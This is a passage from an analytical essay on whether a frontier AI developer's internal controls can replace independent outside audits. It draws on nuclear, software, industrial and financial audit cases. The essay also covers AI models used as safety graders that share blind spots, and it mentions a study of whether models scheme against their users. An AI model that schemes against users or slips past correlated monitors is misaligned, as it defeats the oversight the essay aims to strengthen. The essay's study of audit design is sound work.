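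Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that without this definition, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and one of them might hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from stricter rules about who may do them. The objection still holds, because anyone can check that the definition is missing.

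Reactions differed mostly on whether the accord was a beginning or a settlement. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that the job was done. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that a path towards self-regulation was in many ways a positive step but left other questions open.

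Academics also disagreed. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was meant to balance regulation against the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and cited the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

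On the question of replacement, the signatures matter more than the reactions, because the heads of the largest American developers endorsed outside assessment when no law required them to. They kept control over who does the assessment, what it covers and who reads the result.

### Three lines inside a company

Large companies often organise their own checks using the three-lines model, promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global body. The first line is the people who do the work and run its everyday controls, such as engineers who train a model and watch how it behaves. The second line is a risk or compliance team that sets policy and challenges the engineers' decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks both groups and reports to the board. Outside auditors and regulators are not part of the three lines.

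The accord does not specify whether its internal team is a risk team that answers to management or an audit team that answers to the board. It makes the same team responsible for checking the controls and for getting problems fixed. People who repair a control and then audit it are judging their own work. Gomez and colleagues want people who helped design a control to wait through a cooling-off period before auditing it.

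Their paper is the most detailed account of how internal audit might work at a frontier developer. A chief audit executive would rank the company's risks by likelihood and impact, trace how each could lead to harm, and identify the controls along the way. The board would then approve an audit plan. In the paper's sample plan, auditors spend 100 days on the company's tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, 100 on the classifiers that block harmful output, and 80 on incident response.

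The paper gives a hypothetical example of what such a team might catch. Investigators looking into misuse of a model find that the logs hold too little of the conversation because the company deleted the rest under its ordinary retention rules. The auditors propose keeping flagged sessions longer, and a named manager gets a deadline. An outsider on a short visit could easily miss such a fault.

The paper divides the possible subjects of an audit into three levels.

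| Level | What auditors examine | Evidence they need | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities; whether safeguards block harmful output | Weights, test results, logs | Quickly, as people find new ways round the safeguards | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response | System documents, logs, incident records | More slowly | Medium |
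| Governance | Who may approve a release; how warnings reach the board | Minutes, organisation charts, interviews | Slowest | Low |

No single level of audit is enough. A system audit can establish whether the company would notice somebody bypassing a safeguard, but not how often such attempts succeed. A governance audit can find sound written procedures at a company whose technical controls don't work. Gomez and colleagues consider an audit across all three levels the most resilient, though it has the highest total cost.

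On staffing, they favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. This keeps the most sensitive material with employees while adding skills the company lacks. The mix can change over time. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues think that is adequate for governance and for stable systems, but they would audit more often after a safety incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. Audit plans can also become outdated. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Auditors who made their plan that summer would have ranked this risk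 too low.

Automatic tools could check some controls continuously, with less burden on staff, though somebody then has to check the tools.

Internal auditors are supposed to see everything they need. If the company withholds technical evidence, the paper recommends that they offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not establish. This rule is sensible for outside auditors too, and it would make a shallow audit much harder to mistake for a thorough one.

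AI companies have put little of this design into practice. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that internal or external checks on frontier developers covered company-wide governance. They present internal audit as a complement to external evaluation, so their paper does not support removing external evaluators.

Banks have far more experience with internal audit than AI developers do, but relying on it still makes some of their own specialists uneasy. Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reports warnings from risk managers that the United States is replacing government supervisors with internal auditors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. When an internal report determines how closely the government examines a bank, people in the bank have a stronger reason to influence that report.

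### Secrets and outside access

A developer that shows its model's weights to an outsider gives thieves another place to look for them. Suppose that each of n outside organisations holds a copy and has an independent chance q of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each outside organisation that audits a model adds an illustrative 1% risk of theft, five add about 4.9%. A stolen model cannot be recalled, so a developer may reasonably think that several thorough outside audits could do more harm than the faults they would find.

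The best reply is that an auditor rarely needs a copy. Gomez and colleagues describe three arrangements that companies can combine. Under tiered access, only a few people see the most sensitive material. In a clean room, auditors examine material in a closed environment that the company monitors. The company can also limit how long auditors have access and how many queries they make. For example, OpenAI gave Apollo Research temporary, rate-limited access to the internal reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a study of whether models scheme against their users.

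Some useful audits need no access to the model. METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous levels of ability, and made recommendations based on documents about the method. An auditor checking whether safety warnings reach the board needs meeting minutes and interviews, which would do little to help someone steal a model.

These arrangements also have a drawback, because an auditor with no technical access cannot give any assurance about the model itself. The company and its regulator have to weigh the chance that the auditor finds a serious problem the company missed, multiplied by the harm this prevents, against the added chance of a leak, multiplied by the harm a leak would do. Secure access is worthwhile where it reduces the leak risk by more than it reduces the auditor's chance of finding something. Nobody has good estimates of these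 figures, but a clean room on the company's premises is plainly better than sending out copies.

Internal auditors are a security risk as well, since employees can also steal or leak secrets. Much of what Gomez and colleagues write about theft concerns how many of its secrets a company should share with its own audit team. In-house staff stay within the company's security, but an outsider who works in its building and on its machines mostly does too.

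### Too few auditors

Soon after Illinois passed its audit law, critics asked who would do the audits. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column on a trade site for accountants, Bramwell (2026) wrote that the statute requires an audit and describes "a profession that does not exist".

Audit firms, which have services to sell, disagree. Desai writes that assurance firms have spent decades developing standards of competence and independence for financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy, and that Schellman already applies this experience to AI. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has joined with AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents, to offer a service that combines an established examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

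The two sides are partly talking about different skills. Accountants know how to gather evidence, test whether a control works and resist a client who wants a softer report, while organisations such as METR and Apollo know how to find out what a model can do. Desai accepts that neither expertise automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. A firm that can certify a customer-service agent may be unable to tell whether a frontier model could help somebody build a weapon, so the critics are right about the hardest part of the job.

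The shortage favours internal audit less than it first appears to, because an internal team needs the same rare mixture of skills. Gomez and colleagues list scarce talent among the main weaknesses of in-house audit. Developers can outbid almost anyone for these people. If they hire most of them, the outside profession stays small, which then becomes a reason to keep relying on developers.

A legal duty can help create a supply of auditors, because firms will train them once they expect demand. Illinois gave those firms until 2028. The White House deadline came only three months after the accord, and a developer in a hurry may hire whoever is available. People who would rely on internal controls therefore have a strong argument for the next year or two, because the realistic alternative to a good internal team may be a poor external audit. That is a reason to use both while the profession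 grows, and to be frank about how little the early audits establish.

### When another safeguard makes things worse

A poor audit may do harm even if the company still has all its other controls. The political scientist Scott Sagan gave reasons to think so in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper about guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed more security forces to its nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add still more. Sagan argued that more guards could produce less security.

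Sagan gives three reasons why adding safeguards may not make an organisation safer. An added safeguard can introduce a failure that defeats the others, as when a new guard is secretly working for the attackers. People may leave the work to one another, which Sagan calls social shirking. And an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks that cancel out or outweigh the added protection, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

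Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, illustrates the shirking with a military disaster. In 1994 American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The second pilot was supposed to confirm independently what the first had seen, but couldn't get a clear view and reported only that there were two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly, so the two checks in the design amounted to hardly one in operation.

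In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system and added guards to it. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared failures. A simulation can show that an effect follows from certain assumptions, but not how large it is at a real power station or AI company.

The shared failure to worry about with outside auditors is that someone could steal a model through them, and secure access reduces that risk. Shirking is harder to prevent because both sides can do it. The internal team may relax before an audit, and the auditor may trust the team's files because the team has a good reputation.

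A little arithmetic shows when this would leave a company worse off. Suppose that the internal team misses a share p of serious problems when it works alone, and a larger share p′ when it expects an audit. The auditor then misses a share a of whatever gets past the team. If the auditor's mistakes are independent of the team's, both miss a problem with probability p′ × a. Adding the auditor does harm only if

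p′ × a > p

which means that the team's miss rate has to grow by a factor of more than 1/a. An auditor who misses one problem in ten does harm only by making the team more than ten times worse. One who misses nine in ten does harm if the team's miss rate rises by little more than a tenth. If the auditor tends to overlook the same things as the team, the danger begins sooner. Shirking is therefore a strong argument against weak audits and a poor one against good ones.

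A clean report from an outside auditor can create false comfort through overcompensation. A board that receives one may approve a more capable model, or a release with fewer restrictions, than it would have on its own staff's word. Customers can also be misled, through the same expectations gap found in financial auditing. In Desai's example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and reports favourably, and customers take the result as an endorsement of the whole system. Stating the report's exclusions prominently removes much of the danger. A developer's own safety report can mislead in the same way, and no outsider will have checked what it leaves out.

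Sagan's reasoning applies equally to layers inside a company. Under the White House accord, engineers could count on the internal team to catch their mistakes, the team could count on the auditor, and the board committee could count on all of them. Dropping the auditor would leave most of this reliance in place. A company can reduce it by giving each group a separate job and testing whether the group does it, for instance by planting a known fault in the controls and seeing who reports it.

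## Whether internal and independent checks fail together

A company can plant a known fault to see whether its team reports it. To know what an outside auditor would add, the company also has to find out whether the auditor would miss the same faults as the team. The strict view rests on the assumption that people who work separately mostly make different mistakes. People who would rely on internal controls assume a developer can get enough of that difference internally. Engineers tested versions of both assumptions long before anyone audited an AI developer.

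### One specification, 27 programs

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software very reliable through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the programs vote on each answer. The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

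Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could use textbooks but could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

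Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on only about 1% of inputs. But they failed together far more often than expected by chance. The last column below is calculated from the programs' individual failure rates.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Inputs, out of a million | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 551 | about 126 |
| Three or more | 704 | fewer than 1 |
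| Total | 1,255 | about 127 |

Two of the inputs each caused eight programs to fail. One program written in Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program written in California also failed on all 323.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle they formed, and forgot that the angle could be either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

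The experiment was limited to one task and short programs, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson confined their conclusion to that task. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and some of his former students argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own study, which had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether their programs failed on the same inputs. Counting identical faults can miss shared failures, because some of the Virginia and Irvine programs failed together through faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities did test the assumption that programs fail independently, and also rejected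 it.

Using separate programs still helped a lot. A single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000, while groups of three that used a majority vote failed 4 times in 100,000, or about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed more than 600 times less often than a single program. In the NASA study, majority voting among three programs cut the failure rate about 30-fold.

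An outside auditor and an internal team could do better than these programmers because they can do different jobs. The students all had to solve the same geometry problems, but an auditor can interview staff while the internal team tests the model. If both run the same kind of test on the same model, the experiment suggests that working separately will not be enough to keep them from missing the same problems. A company could ask its internal team which questions it found hardest and have the auditor examine those with a different method.

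### Two breakers at Salem

The Salem 1 nuclear reactor in New Jersey failed to shut itself down twice in four days in February 1983. Reactors of this type stop when circuit breakers cut the power that holds up the control rods, which then drop into the core. Salem had two of these breakers, in case one stuck. On 25 February the protection system sent a valid shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. The operators shut the reactor down by hand after about 30 seconds, and the core was undamaged.

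In each breaker, a small latching device was supposed to turn the electrical signal into the movement that opened the breaker. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) reports the NRC staff's finding that both devices failed for the same main reason, excessive wear, which poor lubrication and improper maintenance had accelerated. The plant had never had a preventive maintenance programme for the breakers. Workers serviced them in January, after one stuck at the neighbouring reactor, but the work orders classed them as unrelated to safety, so the work received no quality review.

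The manual shutdown worked because the operators' switch also activated a second device on each breaker, called a shunt trip, which the automatic signal did not reach. The NRC did not require the shunt trip to meet the standards for safety equipment, and the plant's safety analysis did not rely on it.

Manual shutdown had also hidden the earlier failure. On 22 February the operators happened to press the switch at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, and the reactor stopped. Nobody realised that the automatic system had failed until 26 February, when questions from NRC investigators led the company to re-examine a computer printout. By then the plant had restarted and the breakers had failed again. At a meeting of the NRC's outside safety advisers that May, the consultant E. Epler warned that operators who always followed an automatic shutdown with an immediate manual one would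 conceal failures of the automatic system (ACRS, 1983). One option before the NRC was to have operators shut down at once and check afterwards whether the automatic system had worked.

If an outside evaluator stops a dangerous AI release, people at the company may be relieved and not ask why the internal team had passed it. The company may then keep relying on a broken internal control because the outside evaluator catches what it misses. To help prevent this, the company should record what each check found before the reviewers see one another's results.

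### The rule that followed

The NRC first ordered direct repairs. According to its summary of the case, *Issue 75*, Westinghouse plants, including Salem, had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip. Plants also had to test their different trip mechanisms separately, so that a working one could not hide the failure of another.

In June 1984 the NRC issued a broader rule, 10 CFR 50.62, on what to do when a reactor needs to shut down and its protection system fails. It had been studying this danger for more than a decade and had proposed competing versions of a rule in 1981. According to *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983), Salem led to a concerted effort to finish the work. The staff said existing systems might protect against several random failures, but common causes could still defeat them.

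The Commission explained in the Federal Register that the circuits and breakers in existing systems were redundant but generally identical. The new rule therefore required equipment that worked differently. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox needed a second shutdown system that was different from and independent of the existing one, from the sensors' output to the point where it cut power to the control rods. Boiling water reactors needed another way to insert the rods.

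Westinghouse reactors, the kind that had failed at Salem, did not have to install a second shutdown system. Like other pressurised water reactors, they needed separate equipment to start emergency cooling water and stop the turbine, which limits the harm if the control rods do not drop. The industry's proposal had left out a second shutdown system for Westinghouse plants, and the Commission put a requirement for one into a separate proposed rule so that the public could comment. The current regulation, eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, still does not include that requirement.

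Under NRC guidance, buying breakers from two manufacturers did not by itself make the second system diverse enough. The two systems could share some sensors where separate ones would cost too much or expose workers to radiation, but the NRC preferred separate sensors because sharing could let a single fault affect both systems. In a 1990 letter, the NRC rejected an appeal from reactor owners after the Brunswick plant installed a backup that used trip units similar to those in the main system.

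A second AI audit firm that used the first one's methods would fail the same test. The NRC traces the whole path from the first measurement to the final action and asks at each step what the two channels share.

William Kerr, who chaired the ACRS meeting, pointed out that poor maintenance and management had caused the failure at Salem, and asked how a diverse shutdown system would fix that. The NRC staff replied that diversity would address one part of the problem, because breakers without an automatic shunt trip were especially vulnerable to a common failure. Other programmes, they said, would deal with maintenance and management. Kerr's objection was reasonable, because a company that neglects identical breakers may also neglect a more diverse set.

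### A missing padlock at Buncefield

At the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, two separate safeguards against overfilling a tank both failed. In the early hours of 11 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912. A gauge measured the level and sent it to the control room. A separate switch, set higher, was supposed to sound an alarm and close the valves if the petrol rose too far. According to *Buncefield*, the account of the underlying causes by the British regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority, the gauge stuck shortly after 3 a.m. Its three alarms relied on that reading, so they did not sound, and the switch did not work either.

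The tank overflowed at about 5:37 a.m. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded about 25 minutes later. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days. HSE's *Buncefield response* puts the combined fines and costs for the five companies convicted at almost £10 million.

The two technical faults had little in common. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and nobody had properly identified the cause. Staff sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and did not always log the fault. The switch had a lever for testing, and a padlock was meant to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The contractor's staff seem to have thought that the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. After a periodic test, the unlocked lever could therefore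 stay in or fall into a position that disabled the switch.

The two safeguards shared a weakness in how people maintained them. One contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, installed the switch and maintained the gauge. It did not understand the padlock or investigate why the gauge kept sticking. The site's managers failed to notice that problems with either safeguard made the depot depend more on the other. As the gauge became less reliable, the switch mattered more, and one supervisor asked for a backup switch. Another busy petrol tank had gone without a working switch for at least nine months.

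Buncefield also had independent audits. In 2004 the auditors sensibly recommended that the people who managed risky contracts be competent to do so, but this seems to have led to little change. The regulators concluded that the audits had focused on whether the site had safety systems and had not checked whether those systems were in use or effective. An outsider could have correctly confirmed that Tank 912 had an independent switch, but that would not have made anyone safer. The control-room screen also displayed a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close the tank valves, but it had never been connected, and several supervisors did not know this.

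Trust in an independent channel should therefore depend on its last realistic test, and the test has to leave the channel working. To test this channel, an auditor of an AI company should follow a serious finding from discovery to response. The auditor should confirm that it can still see the systems the company now runs, that a warning reaches someone with the power to act, and that the person does act. A contract that grants these rights is weak evidence that they work in practice.

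### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

Language models can now do much of the reading in a safety review, such as grading another model's answers or searching its logs for misconduct. They have also made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with this again. A developer could just as easily run a dozen AI reviewers and call them separate checks, but how much they would add depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

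*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models on questions from two public leaderboards and a smaller group on judging résumés. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of these. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Errors were more alike when models shared characteristics and when both models were more accurate.

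The finding about accuracy is a problem for auditors because an outside evaluator and the developer would both naturally choose one of the best available models as a grader. Their graders may then overlook the same things.

Earlier and later tests had similar results. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. Errors in the answer key could explain some of these cases, because models that agreed on the correct answer would have been marked wrong.

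*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) tested 15 newer models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the majority often outvoted a model that was right. This is an argument against averaging AI verdicts in a safety review. A developer would do better to have a person investigate the disagreements.

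These figures do not translate directly into an audit failure rate. Two models can choose different wrong answers to an exam question, but reviewers deciding whether a model's behaviour is dangerous can miss a danger in only one way, by judging it safe. The relevant measure is therefore how often both reviewers are wrong about the same case, whereas the 87% figure covers only cases in which models have already failed. The hard cases in safety reviews may also differ from those in legal and academic questions.

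An outside evaluator can still repeat a developer's errors. Suppose both use the same model to judge whether a new chatbot gives dangerous help. If that model mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, the answer passes both reviews. If the evaluator switches to another company's model, that helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

If an evaluator reuses the developer's test questions, both will miss whatever was left out, just as they would if the evaluator relied on the developer's logs. The developer may also have adjusted its safeguards until the chatbot passed those questions, in which case repeating them will confirm little except that the developer ran the test correctly. The evaluator can reduce this overlap by writing some of its own tests and having human experts read a random sample of the answers that the AI grader passed. The sample should include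 answers that both graders passed, because comparing the graders cannot reveal an error they share.

### Measuring the overlap at an AI company

Separate checks are worth having even when they are not fully independent. Voting among programs whose failures overlapped still improved reliability many times over, and a second mechanism on the same breakers stopped the reactor at Salem. But people who were kept apart still made the same mistakes, and different devices still failed together when all of them were neglected. The evidence favours an outsider who uses different methods and information over one who only has a different employer. It does not settle whether a developer could get the same benefit from a second internal team.

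A direct comparison could show whether internal and independent checks miss the same problems. Someone outside all the teams would plant many realistic problems in a company's models, logs and safety files. The company's usual team, a second internal team and an outside auditor would then each review the same material without conferring. The most useful figure would be how many of the problems the usual team missed were caught by each of the other two. The following results are invented to illustrate the method. They assume 200 planted problems, of which the usual team missed 20.

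| Added reviewer | Missed, out of all 200 | Caught, out of the 20 the usual team missed | Expected catches if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second internal team | 20 | 5 | 18 |
| Outside auditor | 50 | 12 | 15 |

The auditor misses more problems overall but is the better addition, so a company that compared only overall scores would choose the wrong check. Comparing which problems each check misses would replace the beta-factor model's illustrative guess about shared failures with a measurement.

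If the second internal team regularly caught as many of the problems the first team missed as the auditor did, the strict view's argument from shared blind spots would be much weaker, though outsiders would still have no reason to take the developer's word. If the auditor caught far more, the developer would find it hard to claim that another internal review gave equal protection.

With only 20 misses, luck could explain much of the gap in the table, so a convincing trial would need several hundred planted problems or repeated rounds. The reviewers should not know which problems are planted. Some of the problems should be expensive to fix and appear shortly before a real release, because commercial pressure may be what makes the internal teams miss the same problems. The planted problems will also be limited to what the planter can imagine, so the company should record, for every serious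 problem that surfaces after release, which checks had looked at the system and passed it.

Even a good trial would reveal more about common failures than about rare ones. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. A trial could therefore show that an auditor shares too many of a developer's blind spots to be much use, but it could not show that their failures would be independent in a rare case that could lead to catastrophe.

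## Whether an independent checker reports different things

A trial with planted faults would show who notices them. But an auditor or employee who notices a serious problem may still leave it out of the report. The chance that people outside a company hear of a problem from a given checker is

P(found) × P(reported if found)

Suppose an internal team finds 90% of serious problems but reports only half of those, while an outside auditor finds 60% and reports 90% of those. Outsiders would hear about 45% of the problems from the team and 54% from the auditor, even though the team is much better at finding them. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the difference between two claims that people often confuse. Supporters of internal controls mostly argue that insiders find more problems, while critics who point to the employer's interest mostly argue that insiders report a smaller share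 of what they find. The best evidence on honest reporting comes from factories in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator to see whether different incentives would make the auditors more honest (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

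Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work. The system did have sensible rules on paper: audit teams needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. They inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

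The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. Both groups had third-party auditors, so the experiment compared two kinds of outside audit. The new system worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
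- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges never audited the plants in the study themselves.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

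Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
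| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors also reported readings just under the limit for some very clean plants, probably because inventing a number was cheaper than measuring.

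Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mostly because of a reduction in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts. Those plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or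 cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This suggests that pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise when the pay change began. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, and warned that the effect might fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

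Anyone who wants to replace outside auditors of AI with internal controls can point out that outside auditors in Gujarat were close to useless under the ordinary arrangement, which Illinois also uses. But a better-designed outside audit worked, and the study didn't test internal audit as an alternative at any of the plants. Giving internal auditors the same incentives would be difficult, since their employer assigns their work and sets their pay.

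AI auditors may also behave better than Gujarat's did, because there are few of them and a public failure could ruin one. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in a market with few firms, but because of recent American history they doubt that it is enough without oversight.

They also cite evidence that separation from sales can affect a team's judgement within a single firm. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a credit-rating agency and found that the internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. An internal team can evidently be more accurate than its colleagues, at least when it does not have to keep the client happy. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and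 the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### Outside attestation of financial controls

American public companies are a closer comparison for AI developers. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess the controls that keep their company's accounts accurate. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to give an opinion, called an attestation, on those controls. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with a public float below $75 million from the attestation requirement, according to GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013). Public float is the market value of the shares that ordinary investors can trade. Newly listed companies can also be exempt for up to five years.

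An outside auditor still checks exempt companies' accounts. The exemption removes one layer of outside checking, so it is a milder change than replacing an AI developer's only outside auditor.

From 2021 to 2024, according to figures from the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, managers reported at least one serious weakness in their controls at an average of about 42% of companies in the smallest category, 16% in the middle category and 5% in the largest. The smallest companies are exempt from having an auditor check their controls, so managers without that check are clearly willing to admit weaknesses. But the gap is weak evidence about honesty, because small companies also tend to have worse controls, and managers who expect an auditor may fix a weakness before the year-end assessment.

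Figures on whether companies fix their weaknesses are a little more useful. Of the smallest companies that reported a weakness in 2024, 69% had also reported one in each of the previous three years, compared with 30% in the middle category and 11% among the largest. An outside auditor may push companies to fix weaknesses, but the smallest companies also have less money to do so.

When managers and auditors both give an opinion on a company's controls, they almost always agree. SEC staff found only two disagreements in all the years and companies for which they had both reports. But each side learns what the other has found before either publishes, and managers have little reason to claim that their controls work when the auditor is about to contradict them. The agreement therefore doesn't prove that the auditor adds nothing. In a 2011 study, SEC staff concluded that auditors' testing had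 generally led companies to disclose deficiencies that managers had not disclosed before. Agreement between an AI developer and its auditor could be equally hard to interpret.

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated the exemption's savings and costs from 2007 to 2014. Exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees, but some failed to disclose that their controls were ineffective. Those that did not fix the problems had operating performance $719 million lower. Non-disclosure also delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

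The $935 million is a loss that shareholders suffered later than they should have, and investors who bought in the meantime overpaid to the benefit of those who sold, so it should not simply be added to the $719 million. But the $719 million alone is nearly twice the savings. Shareholders of all exempt companies shared the savings, while the costs fell on shareholders of the minority that misreported. A typical exempt company could therefore be right to think it was better off without the auditor, even if the exemption cost more than it saved overall.

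In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to some small companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues compared them with companies that still needed an attestation. Many of the newly exempt companies stopped obtaining one, but unlike earlier research, the study found no significant difference in how often managers disclosed weaknesses or in the quality of financial reports. The SEC suggests that older results may no longer hold because auditors now have years of experience with controls, and auditing standards require them to consider controls during an ordinary audit even when they give no opinion on them. A company that has had an attestation for years may also keep its good habits for some time after the attestations stop.

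The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 98 companies that lost their exemption from auditor attestation and found that their audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 in that year, partly because of the attestation. Fewer than 6% of exempt companies chose to obtain an attestation in 2024. Managers at the rest presumably thought that it wasn't worth the price, although the SEC notes that managers may ignore benefits to people outside the company. Those benefits can be large. In one study, investors gave weight to an auditor's confirmation that a problem had been fixed. When companies that had reported weak controls then received a clean opinion from their auditor, their cost of equity, the return that investors demand, fell by about 1.5 percentage points on average.

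The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) sets out a 19 May proposal to require an attestation only from companies with a public float of at least $2 billion and at least five years of public reporting. That would exempt about 1,600 more companies, roughly 60% of those now subject to the requirement. The SEC estimates that the whole package, which also reduces other disclosures, would save companies about $1.9 billion a year. The companies eligible for the package's new concessions represent only about 6% of total public float.

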